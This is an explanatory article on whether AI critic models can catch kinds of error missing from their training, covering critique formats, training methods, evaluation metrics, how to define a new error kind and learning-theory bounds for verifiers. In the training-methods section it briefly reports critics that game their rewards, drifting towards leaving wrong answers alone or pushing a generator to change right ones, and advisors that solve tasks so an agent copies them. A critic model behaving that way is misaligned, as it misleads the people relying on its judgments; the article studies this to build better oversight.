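# Can AI critiques find kinds of error absent from their training data?

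## What a critique is and how a model learns to write one

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models write code, proofs and essays, and people increasingly use them to check such work too. A critique is a text that identifies what is wrong with a piece of work, and where. A critic is a model that writes critiques or judges whether work is faulty or sound. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day as of October 2025.

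Critics learn mostly from examples of faulty work, but programmers and scientists keep making mistakes that nobody has catalogued. The question is whether a critic can find kinds of error absent from its training, or only new instances of familiar kinds. A kind of error here means a class of faults that share a cause, such as a program reading memory past the end of the space allocated to it, and an instance is a single case. The answer depends a good deal on what a critic produces and what its training rewards.

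### A critique of a short program

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes a short example of a critique. The task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converts the path to its full form and then uses `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`. In a comment on that line, CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained on code, wrote that the check is insecure because users could get around it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. It suggested `os.path.commonpath()` as a better test.

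Both objections are correct. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` begins with the right eight characters, so it passes the check even though it is in another directory. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, so a link inside `/safedir` can lead anywhere on the disk while its own path looks harmless. The proposed repair, comparing whole directory names, fixes only the first problem unless the program also works out where links lead before it compares.

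The critic's input was the task and the solution, and its output was a comment on a particular line. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this format in general terms. The critic receives a question and an answer, then writes one or more comments, each tied to a quotation from the answer. Other critics follow a different template. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that writes an analysis, then suggestions, then a judgment of "correct" or "incorrect". Some critics can also use more than the task and the solution. For example, the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues built can read the whole code base and run the code.

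### Verdicts and step scores

A bare verdict on the same function would be a single word, "flawed". A reward model, which scores work mainly so that another model can learn from the scores, might return 0.1 out of 1 for the whole solution. A process reward model scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the model learned to predict the label as a single token at the end of each step. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct gives a score for the solution.

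In one problem from their labelling screen, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. Suppose a solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and then writes 5x = 6x − 7. A process reward model might give these four steps 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05, which multiply to about 0.05. These scores show where the mistake is, and a critique would add that the 2 multiplies the 7 as well, so the right-hand side should be 6x − 14 and the numerator is 14.

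Many systems mix these forms. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates reward models that output only a number from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the reward from it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three versions of one base model: one answers Yes or No, one labels each step, and one gives a written reason with each label.

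The written reason in a critique matters a lot when the error is unfamiliar. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the scores from process reward models as opaque, with no explanation for each step's score. If the score drops at a new kind of error, nobody can tell from the score whether the model responded to the error or to odd phrasing nearby. A critique gives a reason that a person can check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reason is often wrong even when the verdict is right, so a fair test of a critic has to check both.

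### Three ways to train a critic

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which normally includes bug reports, code reviews and published corrections. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of material for one task, such as critique. The model has therefore already been trained on many critiques before fine-tuning begins, and removing a kind of error from the fine-tuning data does not remove it from the pretraining data.

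The simplest way to fine-tune a critic is to have it imitate written critiques. OpenAI began this line of work when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of text summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Readers with access to the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers without them. On summaries that people had written to mislead, the critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

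Each training example consists of a task x, an answer y and a critique c. Training adjusts the model to make the tokens of that critique more probable, which means lowering the loss

L = −Σ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the critique only. The task and the answer are context, and the model gets no credit for predicting them.

A model can also write the example critiques. The critic in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), which judges proposals for machine-learning experiments, was first trained on about 11,000 critiques by Google's Gemini model. Xie and colleagues had a model write its own examples, using the results of running each program against its tests as hints. In some cases the hint included the exact input on which the program failed, along with the expected and actual outputs. They then trained the model to produce the same critique without the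 hint. Imitation training rewards a critic for resembling its examples, whoever wrote them, so it doesn't reward the critic for pointing out a fault that the writers overlooked.

The other two methods use reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same input, each output gets a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires a way to score outputs but no example answer.

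One source of scores is human opinion. McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of each answer and had contractors rate them from 1 to 7 on a number of points, including whether a critique left out any severe problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. People cannot rate the millions of critiques that reinforcement learning consumes, so a reward model learned to predict their overall rankings, and the critic then trained against the reward model. Liu and colleagues give the standard loss for learning from comparisons:

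L = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred critique scores one point above the other, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the reward model in effect gives a 73% chance to the choice that the person made. Training widens that margin.

Ratings can teach a critic to write better criticisms than those in its examples, because a person can recognise a good criticism without being able to write it. The method is still limited by what raters can recognise. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to validate an obscure claim, and may not notice an important problem that every critique they see has missed. Both problems seem especially likely with unfamiliar kinds of error.

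The remaining method scores a critique by what happens next. Xie and colleagues give a program and a critique of it to a second model, the generator, whose own weights stay fixed. The generator revises the program, and the critique earns 1 if the revision passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The critic writes a group of critiques for the same program, and training compares each reward Rᵢ with the rest of the group:

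Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose two critiques in a group of eight lead to a working program. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for the two successful critiques and −0.58 for the other six. Training makes the successful critiques more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

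This scheme is the most promising of the three for finding errors outside anyone's catalogue, because nobody has to describe the fault or even know what it is. But the tests must be able to expose the fault, and the critic must find it at least once in its group of attempts. The scheme can also reward critiques that don't deserve it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a critic rewarded only for correct revisions drifted towards leaving answers alone, including wrong ones. When the reward was weighted towards repairing wrong answers, the critic too often persuaded the generator to change right ones. They added a separate reward for correctly judging whether the original answer was right.

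Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, extend the idea to agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. The critic comments at a random point in the task and is rewarded if the agent eventually succeeds. They warn that on short tasks the critic's best strategy may be to solve the problem and have the agent copy the answer, so the agent's success would not show that the critic had found a fault. Where no test exists, as with essays, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique according to how often a judge prefers the revision to the original, so the reward is again limited by what the judge can notice.

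In practice, developers combine methods. Xie and colleagues and *Verify Less, Evolve More* both train their critics first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, partly because an untrained critic so rarely writes anything useful that there is little to reward.

All three methods also need a supply of flawed work, and it matters where that work comes from. An on-policy error is a mistake that the model being trained or tested made without being asked to. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as when a critic trained on short programs has to review a large code base.

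### Measuring how much a critic catches

Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, of which 20 contain a fault and 80 are sound.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound solutions | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the critic flags, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults, 15 out of 23, or 65%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound work that it wrongly flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 70% here. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a critic that never flagged anything would judge 80 of the 100 solutions correctly, compared with 87 for this critic.

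Papers calculate F1 in different ways. ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which critics must find the earliest wrong step. Rahman and colleagues report an F1 on it that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on error-free ones. By that formula, the critic in the table would score 82% instead of 70%, provided it had also identified the right step in all 15 cases.

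Precision often decides whether anyone keeps a critic switched on. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a finding to a programmer as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. If 65% of a reviewer's comments are correct, each one saves 22 minutes on average, but if only 30% are correct, each one loses six. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted missing more real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. A reviewer tuned this way presumably drops its least certain findings first, and these may well include faults unlike anything in its training data.

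Of the 20 flawed solutions, 18 might contain familiar kinds of error and two a new kind. If the critic caught 15 of the 18 and neither of the two, its recall would be 83% on the familiar kinds and zero on the new one, but the overall figures would be the same as in the table. An evaluation that reported only the 75% recall or the F1 would not reveal this failure, and the rarer the new kind is in the test set, the less it can affect the average.

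Two cases are too few to establish the failure, though. A critic that catches half of all errors of the new kind would miss both cases one time in four. A test needs many instances of each new kind, and it needs to report the false alarm rate alongside recall, because a critic that flags everything has perfect recall.

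## When a kind of error counts as new

Measuring a critic's recall on new kinds of error requires first deciding which errors are new. The claim that a critic found something new can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that an AI critic found a new kind of error may mean only that it found a new instance of a familiar kind. For example, the fine-tuning data included programs that read past the end of an array, and the critic then caught the same fault in another program. A stronger claim is that the fine-tuning data contained no examples of that kind of error, although the pretraining text probably included textbook chapters and bug reports about it. A still stronger claim is that nothing in any training text was about that kind of error. The strongest claim is that no person had identified it.

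A kind of error can be new to a model without being new to people, for example if researchers described it after the model's training ended. A kind that is new to everyone can also be common in the training data. In the C language, `printf(name)` prints a name, but if a user enters a name containing `%x`, the function treats those characters as an instruction and prints part of the program's memory. Programmers wrote lines like this for decades, but security researchers didn't widely recognise them as a way to attack programs until around 2000. A model trained on code from the early 1990s would see many instances of the fault and almost no descriptions of it, and might well learn that such lines are normal. So it matters whether a test removes descriptions of a kind of error from the training data, instances of it, or both.

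### Three cases

A known weakness in an unfamiliar program is the easiest case to classify. *VULPO* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel. A function calls a helper that allocates memory for a piece of text, then uses the result without checking that the allocation succeeded. If memory has run out, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and using it can crash the system. A small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently judged the function safe when shown only that function, but recognised the missing check once the prompt included the helper's code. The flaw was hard to find because the evidence was in another function. It was catalogued in 2025, but programmers have been forgetting null checks for decades, so it is a new instance of a known kind of error.

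Li and colleagues also built a small test of what they call unseen vulnerabilities. It has 31 pairs, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and every repair is dated after the knowledge cutoff of all the models they compared. The models ranked much as they had on the main test, which suggests that memorised cases don't explain the earlier results. But they chose the pairs by date, so the test measures performance on new instances rather than new kinds of vulnerability. The pairs are also too few to show much about any single kind.

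A familiar sign error in an unfamiliar field of mathematics is harder to classify. Suppose the fine-tuning data included school algebra in which someone turned −(a − b) into −a − b, and the critic is then given a proof in differential geometry. The proof uses the wedge product, for which dx ∧ dy = −dy ∧ dx, and its writer has swapped the two factors without changing the sign. Both mistakes produce a wrong sign. If the writer knew the rule but dropped the minus sign while copying, the error comes from ordinary carelessness and is a new instance of a familiar kind. If the writer assumed that order doesn't matter, as in ordinary multiplication, the error comes from a false belief about wedge products and is a different kind. The finished proof may not show which happened.

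The remaining case is a weakness closely related to one in the training data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, gives separate numbers to out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787). The same programming mistake can cause either. If an array has positions 0 to 9, a loop that runs on to position 10 makes an out-of-bounds read if it copies items from the array, and an out-of-bounds write if it copies items into it. MITRE advises programmers to prevent such reads by checking the calculation of every length, buffer size and offset, which works just as well for writes. A single word can also decide the label. Part of the data for *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a model that detects vulnerabilities, takes its labels from crash reports, where "overflow" with "read" gives one number and "overflow" with "write"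 gives the other.

A critic trained on out-of-bounds writes that catches an out-of-bounds read has found a new kind of error if errors are classified by catalogue number, but only a new instance of a known kind if they are classified by cause.

### How finely to divide errors

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes four levels of weakness. Pillars are the most abstract, such as "Incorrect Calculation". Classes are more specific but usually don't depend on a particular language or technology. Bases have enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent the weakness, and variants are narrower still. Path traversal, the fault in the `/safedir` function, is a base, and so is the `printf` weakness. Out-of-bounds reads and writes are separate bases in the class that covers operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, so removing the whole class from fine-tuning makes a much harder test than removing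 only the reads. Hardly any software fault is new at the level of pillars, but a great many are new at the level of variants.

Some faults also fit more than one category. MITRE describes chains, in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. For example, a program may calculate how much memory to allocate and get a number larger than the computer can store. The number wraps around to a small one, so the program allocates too little memory and later writes past the end of it. A critic trained on buffer overflows might flag the write and miss the arithmetic that caused it. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Views* quotes MITRE as saying that its team members often classified issues the same way, but that "ambiguous classification can still happen".

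*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels that people often confuse when they count language models' errors: failure events, labelled categories, underlying modes and remedies. What counts as new in the array example depends on which level is used.

| Level | Example | Is it new to a critic trained only on out-of-bounds writes? |
|---|---|---|
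| Failure event | A particular program crashes while reading position 10 of a ten-item array | Yes |
| Labelled category | Out-of-bounds read, CWE-125 | Yes |
| Underlying mode | The programmer treats the array's length as its last position | No |
| Remedy | A language that checks array positions automatically | No |

Published lists sort errors into labelled categories, which depend on what Arbuzov and colleagues call "the taxonomer's resolution choices". Nobody can observe the underlying failure modes directly, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely the labels match them. Some labels clearly don't match them at all. The researchers report that two labels, AssertionError and NameError, cover 86% of models' failures on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. An AssertionError typically means that the program ran and failed a test, so the label covers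 almost every possible mistake in logic. If these labels defined the kinds of error, a critic would hardly ever find a new kind of logical error.

Grouping errors by their remedies may seem more objective, and it works for engineers deciding what to build, but it makes the question about critics circular. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that giving a model a Python interpreter removes errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates, so these five categories share one remedy. In their proof that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible failure, they count a failure as new if the fixes for all the earlier ones don't cover it. If two errors count as the same kind whenever the same training enables a critic to catch both, no critic can ever catch a new kind, because catching it would show that it wasn't new. The kinds have to be defined before the test, on grounds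 other than the critic's performance.

The level also affects what counts as finding an error. Li and colleagues examined 6,560 answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 about vulnerable code. In 5,527 of them the model correctly judged the code vulnerable, but 65.5% of those answers gave the wrong CWE number. The stated cause was wrong or unrelated in 14.3% of the 1,907 answers with the right number, and correct in 7.5% of those with the wrong number. By these figures, only about a third of the correct verdicts came with the correct cause. A test that scores only verdicts could therefore credit a critic with discovering a new kind of error when its criticism was about something else.

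New categories also become rarer as a list grows. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. If growth is as fast as their formula allows, at their preferred setting it takes about 15 times as many failures to find five more categories and about 220 times as many to find ten more. This setting is rough because it comes from the final counts of a few published lists, not from tracking how any list grew. Dividing the same failures more finely would also give different numbers. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, waiting for new kinds of error to turn up is a slow way to build a test, which is a good reason to remove a familiar kind from the training data instead.

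### Do the categories reflect real structure?

If errors fall into natural groups, there is a correct way to divide them, and it is clearer what makes a kind new. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tried to derive the groups from the errors themselves. They collected step-by-step reasoning about supplied documents from ten models. One of the ten, Qwen3.5-27B, then described in its own words what was wrong with each step it considered faulty, more than 30,000 in all. Software converted each description into numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar ones into 138 clusters, which people merged into eight categories. The categories include reversed reasoning, such as treating "if A then B" as "if B then A", and contradicting the source document.

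The number of groups depended heavily on the wording of the descriptions. At first, almost 11,000 errors of deduction fell into one cluster because the critiques were generic, such as "the conclusion does not follow". Pham and colleagues then prompted for the logical structure of each error. This split the deductive errors into 53 clusters, which people merged into four of the eight categories.

To check whether the categories merely reflected Qwen's wording, the researchers had Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different developer, criticise the same steps. They assigned each of its critiques to the nearest of the original clusters, and the average similarity was 0.849 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For errors of fact, each category's share changed by no more than about three percentage points, but for errors of deduction, the share of reversed reasoning fell from 25.7% to 13.3%. When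 they repeated the process from scratch with Gemma's critiques, people again merged the clusters into the same eight categories.

This is decent evidence that the categories don't depend on one model, but weaker evidence that errors really come in these eight kinds. Every critique has a nearest cluster, so the first check could not have placed anything outside the eight. The high similarity suggests a good fit, but two texts about faulty reasoning are likely to be fairly similar whatever the fault. The repeat from scratch avoids this problem, but people merged the clusters. They put one named "Contextual Contradiction" under contradiction, and one named "Direct Contextual Contradiction" under wrong argument reading, a category of deductive error. The names alone would not have led to that division. The clustering also required at least 50 descriptions per cluster and left 14% of Qwen's descriptions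 unclustered, so it could not have identified a rare kind of error.

Shared vocabulary could explain much of the agreement. Both models presumably learned to discuss reasoning from similar textbooks, forums and exam guides, and would use similar phrases for similar-looking faults even if the causes differed. Their agreement therefore can't show whether two categories of error have different causes, but a training experiment could provide evidence. For example, if training a model on conditional statements reduced its reversed reasoning but left its overstated conclusions unchanged, that would suggest that the two have different causes.

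### A complete list is not a test of new kinds

In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for assistants that use software tools, for example to book bus tickets. They defined eight kinds of error, such as calling a tool before the user has supplied the necessary details, or claiming to have made a booking without calling any tool. They used a language model to plant 300 errors of each kind in sound conversations. In discussing whether the critic generalises to new error types, they report a result that is easy to misread: a human inspection of 100 conversations with a real assistant, Claude 3 Sonnet, found no errors outside the eight categories.

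If every error in those conversations belonged to a kind the critic was trained on, its recall on unseen kinds is undefined, because there were none to catch or miss. The finding is about how well the list covers one assistant's mistakes, and broad categories made them easier to cover. The categories include using the wrong tool, supplying the wrong details, inventing information and misreading a result, and it's hard to think of a mistake with a single tool that wouldn't fit a category on the list. The conversations also allowed only one tool call per turn, and Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that several calls in a turn would require new error types.

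The critic's prompt also listed the eight types and told it to look for those, so it had no natural way to report a ninth. To test it on an unseen type, researchers would have to leave one of the eight out of both the training data and the prompt. The prompt matters because a list of types can help a lot by itself. When Pham and colleagues removed the category descriptions from Gemma-4-31B's prompt, its F1 at detecting faulty steps fell from 77.5% to 68.8%.

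### How to show that a kind was absent

The most direct method is to remove a category of error from the fine-tuning data. If the labels are accurate, this ensures that the critic was fine-tuned on no examples with that label. But closely related errors remain, and the pretraining data is unchanged. Descriptions of the removed error may also remain in the fine-tuning data, because critiques of sound work often go through possible faults to rule them out. One sample analysis in *VulnLLM-R* checks a single function for null-pointer errors, out-of-bounds access and the use of freed memory, and finds none. Removing every program that misuses freed memory would leave passages like this, which show a critic how to check for that error.

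Researchers can also test on material dated after the model's training cutoff, as Li and colleagues did. If the stated cutoff is accurate and no later round of training added newer text, the training text did not include the particular repair or report. But flawed code is usually older than its repair, so the model may have been trained on the code without any description of the flaw. A scientific paper's date also doesn't rule out earlier exposure to its error if the training text included a public retraction notice explaining it. To show by this method that a kind of error is new, researchers would need to find one first described after the cutoff and check that nobody had described it earlier under another name.

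Another precaution is to remove test items that overlap with the training text. *VulnLLM-R* removed samples that shared a run of at least 20 tokens. This excludes long verbatim copies, but not a program with the same mistake and different variable names. It is therefore a useful check on whether instances of an error are new, but provides almost no evidence about whether the kind of error is new.

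The strongest method is to invent a task with its own rules. Researchers might create a notation in which a certain symbol reverses the two symbols before it, then write calculations in it and plant errors in them. If they do this after the model's training has ended and keep the material private, no training text can contain the rules or examples. The cause of the errors may still be familiar, though. Breaking a stated rule is already one of the eight categories in GRACE, and a critic may need only the ability to compare work with instructions. The researchers also have to explain the rules in the prompt, whereas an unfamiliar error in real work often breaks a rule that nobody has written down. Success would therefore show that a critic can apply new rules, but not that it can notice a fault without a rule to check against.

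Researchers can seldom show that a kind of error was absent from a commercial model's pretraining data, because developers generally don't publish the training text. Even if outsiders could search it, they might miss a kind that the text describes in other words, in another language or through a single worked example. Li and colleagues concede that it is hard to eliminate leakage completely even for publicly listed vulnerabilities, which each have their own number and a dated repair, while a kind of error often has neither. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can at least show that a kind was new to their own fine-tuning data. Those who test a finished commercial model usually can't, because the developer keeps its fine-tuning data secret too.

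## The argument that a critic cannot reach beyond its examples

A short argument suggests that training cannot prepare a critic for a new kind of error:

1. A critic learns to find faults from work that someone has labelled as faulty.
2. The labels constrain the critic only on work that resembles those examples.
3. Work containing a new kind of error does not resemble them.
4. Therefore nothing makes the critic catch the new kind.

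The conclusion is that the critic's training gives no reason to expect it to catch the error. The critic might still flag the error by luck, or because it flags a lot of work. Part of the argument is a theorem, but all three premises need qualifying.

### How far the premises hold

Critics learn from correct work as well as labelled faults. Their fine-tuning data usually includes sound work, and their pretraining text contains a huge number of correct proofs and working programs. But examples of correct work can leave a learner too lenient. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees true statements one at a time and must eventually decide whether a model's output contains anything false. They proved that it can succeed only if it can also work out exactly which statements are true, and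 for most collections of possibilities it can't do that from true statements alone. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner that guesses too broadly never sees a counterexample. If a learner concluded from a list of correct sums that every sum is correct, no further correct sum would contradict it.

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that adding false statements, labelled as false, makes detection possible for every countable collection. But they assumed that every possible statement eventually appears with its label, so their result does not guarantee detection of a kind of error that never appears.

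The claim about resemblance is right about the labels but not about training as a whole. Suppose two critics get the same 1,000 labelled additions of two-digit numbers. One learns to add, and the other memorises the answers. They agree on every training example but disagree on three-digit numbers. The labels alone don't determine which approach a critic learns, but its design and earlier training might strongly favour one.

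Whether a new error resembles the old ones also depends on what the critic compares. A critic that compares the index with the length of the array can treat out-of-bounds reads and writes alike.

### Matching a known fault and checking against a standard

The main objection to the argument is that a critic doesn't need an example of a fault if it can derive the correct result. A fault is a departure from what is correct, so the critic can find it by comparing the work with its own result.

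Suppose Jane has 5 apples and receives 8 more, and a solution reads, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A critic has been trained on copying mistakes, such as a solution that correctly calculates 13 and then gives the answer as 16. It may have learned to flag solutions in which the calculated result differs from the final answer. If so, it would miss the error here, because both numbers are 16. This is called matching, where the critic looks for a feature of the errors it was trained on.

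A critic that checks would add 5 and 8, get 13, and flag the 16. It would also flag 3 (a forgotten ten), 40 (multiplication instead of addition) and 58 (the digits written side by side), even if it had seen no examples of these mistakes in training. Comparing the answer with 13 doesn't reveal which mistake the writer made, though, so the critic might still give the wrong cause.

A model that can derive the right answer may not use it when checking a solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave problems like this to four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). Each test paired a faulty solution with a sound one, and the model had to judge both correctly. When the error was only in the sum or only in the final answer, average accuracy ranged from about 60% for the weakest model to 99% for the best. When the same wrong number appeared in both places,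 all four models had serious difficulty, even though they could calculate the sums with 100% accuracy. The weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged only about 12% of these pairs correctly.

The researchers traced the failure to parts of the models' middle layers that compare digits before the correct sum is fully available in later layers. When they copied Qwen's internal state from layer 22 back into layer 1, its accuracy on these errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The model had been matching digits even though it had the information needed to check the sum. These were small models giving one-word verdicts on single-digit additions. A critic that writes out its own calculation first may well avoid the problem, because the result is then in the text it reads.

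Checking also fails when the critic doesn't know enough. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a model judged another model's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The answers the judge accepted were hardly more likely to be right than those it rejected, which the paper attributes to the judge's lack of subject knowledge.

However, a critic can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have found. For example, a logic puzzle may ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding that combination can be extremely hard, but testing a proposed one is easy because the critic only has to check each condition.

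The objection therefore works when the critic has a standard it can apply. The rules of arithmetic provide one for Jane's apples, but the rules of Python don't determine which files a function should refuse. A critic has to get that from the task description or guess what the programmer wanted.

### What a labelled sample guarantees

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out mathematically what examples can guarantee. They call their model a verifier because it gives a verdict without a written critique. It is a function

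h(x₀, x₁ … xₜ) = YES or NO,

where x₀ is a problem and x₁ … xₜ are the steps of a solution so far. The verifier should answer YES if the latest step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO if it doesn't. To judge a whole solution, it runs on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first NO marks the first faulty step, and nothing after that counts. In Jane's case the verifier should answer NO at "5 + 8 = 16". The next step, that she has 16 apples, does follow from the false one.

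In what the researchers call simple verification, the learner receives a random sample of traces, each consisting of a problem and a step-by-step solution. Every trace has a label that either marks it as sound or gives the first faulty step. The learner also has a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is assumed to be perfect, and it picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the sample. The number of traces it needs is

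m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the error rate allowed on new traces, and δ is the allowed probability of ending up with a worse verifier than that.

A candidate that is wrong on at least a share ε of all traces has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm), of getting all m sampled traces right. With |H| candidates, the probability that at least one such candidate does so is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

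Suppose there are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, so m = 18.47/0.05, or about 370 labelled traces. With that many traces, there is at least a 99% chance that the learner's verifier is wrong on no more than 5% of new traces. Doubling the number of candidates requires only 14 more traces.

The 5% error allowance applies to all traces together. Suppose one kind of error makes up 1% of them. A sample of 370 would contain about four examples on average, and about 2.4% of samples would contain none. If a verifier judged those four correctly but missed every later case, its error rate would rise by only one percentage point, so the guarantee would still hold. To ensure that the verifier misjudges no more than a tenth of these cases, the learner would have to set ε to 0.001, which would require about 18,500 traces.

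Even that doesn't help with a kind of error that is outside the distribution altogether. Its share of the traces is zero, so a critic that misses it every time adds nothing to its error rate, however small ε is. To this extent, the theory supports the original argument.

The verifier's own feedback can also create unfamiliar errors. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that learns from a verifier that one of its steps is wrong, replaces the step and tries again. The new attempt no longer comes from the distribution that produced the training traces. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case, in which a model proposes ordinary steps until the verifier wrongly rejects a good one, and then often proposes a particular faulty step. Because a perfect verifier never rejects a good step, its demonstrations almost never include this fault. A verifier trained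 on those demonstrations must either reject a lot of sound work or accept faults far more often than one trained on the consequences of its own verdicts.

The formula is a poor estimate of how many labelled traces a real critic needs. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can be configured in 2 to the power of 16 billion ways, so the formula would require more than 200 billion labelled traces. Developers train useful critics on far fewer, so something besides the labels must account for much of their ability. The formula makes more sense for choosing among existing critics, an example Balcan and colleagues give. Choosing from 1,000 of them would take about 230 traces at the same settings, provided one of them was perfect. If none was, the learner could only hope to choose one nearly as good as the best, and it might miss the same kinds of error as the best one.

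### Learning from correct solutions

Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger goal, called trustable verification. On most new problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, including those with faults unlike any a model has made before. It learns from a gold-standard list of all the solutions that count as correct for each training problem, and the list is assumed to be short.

The method turns those correct solutions into examples of faults. Suppose a problem has one correct solution of ten steps, and the writer can choose from 1,000 possible steps at each point. Any faulty solution must first depart from the correct one at one of the ten points, by taking one of the 999 other steps. The learner labels all 9,990 of these possible first departures as faulty. A verifier that rejects them all will reject every faulty solution to that problem, whatever the cause of the fault,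 because it will stop at the first wrong step.

The sample size formula is the same as before, except that m now counts problems and ε is the share of new problems on which the verifier may fail. With the earlier numbers, 370 problems are enough for a verifier that, on at least 95% of new problems, accepts all the gold-standard solutions and no others.

This is an exception to the original argument, since nobody has to collect or even imagine the faults. But it doesn't show that a learner can generalize from some kinds of error to others, because the method generates every possible first mistake on the training problems, so no kind of wrong step is missing from the examples. The guarantee also covers only new problems from the same distribution, so a verifier trained on school algebra would have no guarantee on differential geometry.

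The method requires a finite set of possible steps, and in practice a small one. In the example, 370 problems produce about 3.7 million faulty steps. If a step were any sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10⁹⁴ possible steps, too many for any computer to list.

The verifier may also reject valid solutions missing from the gold-standard source. If the source solves Jane's problem by writing 5 + 8 = 13, the verifier may reject a solution that adds 5 and 5 and then 3. In one version of the goal, the verifier rejects any step that leaves the gold-standard path, even a valid one. When each problem has only one listed solution, such a verifier can solve the problem itself by trying every possible first step until one gets a YES, then every possible second step, and so on. A critic this reliable would already contain the solution, which fits the objection that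 finding faults depends on knowing what is correct.

### When one correct solution is not enough

Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that gets one random correct solution per problem and no faulty ones. It keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and it accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution, but it may reject correct ones.

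Without further assumptions, the sample the learner needs can grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. The researchers show this by dividing all the possible solutions to one problem into |H| groups. Every solution in one group is faulty, all the others are correct, and the learner doesn't know which group is faulty. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct solution rules out its own group but gives no information about the rest, so the learner has to see examples from nearly every group before it can identify the faulty one.

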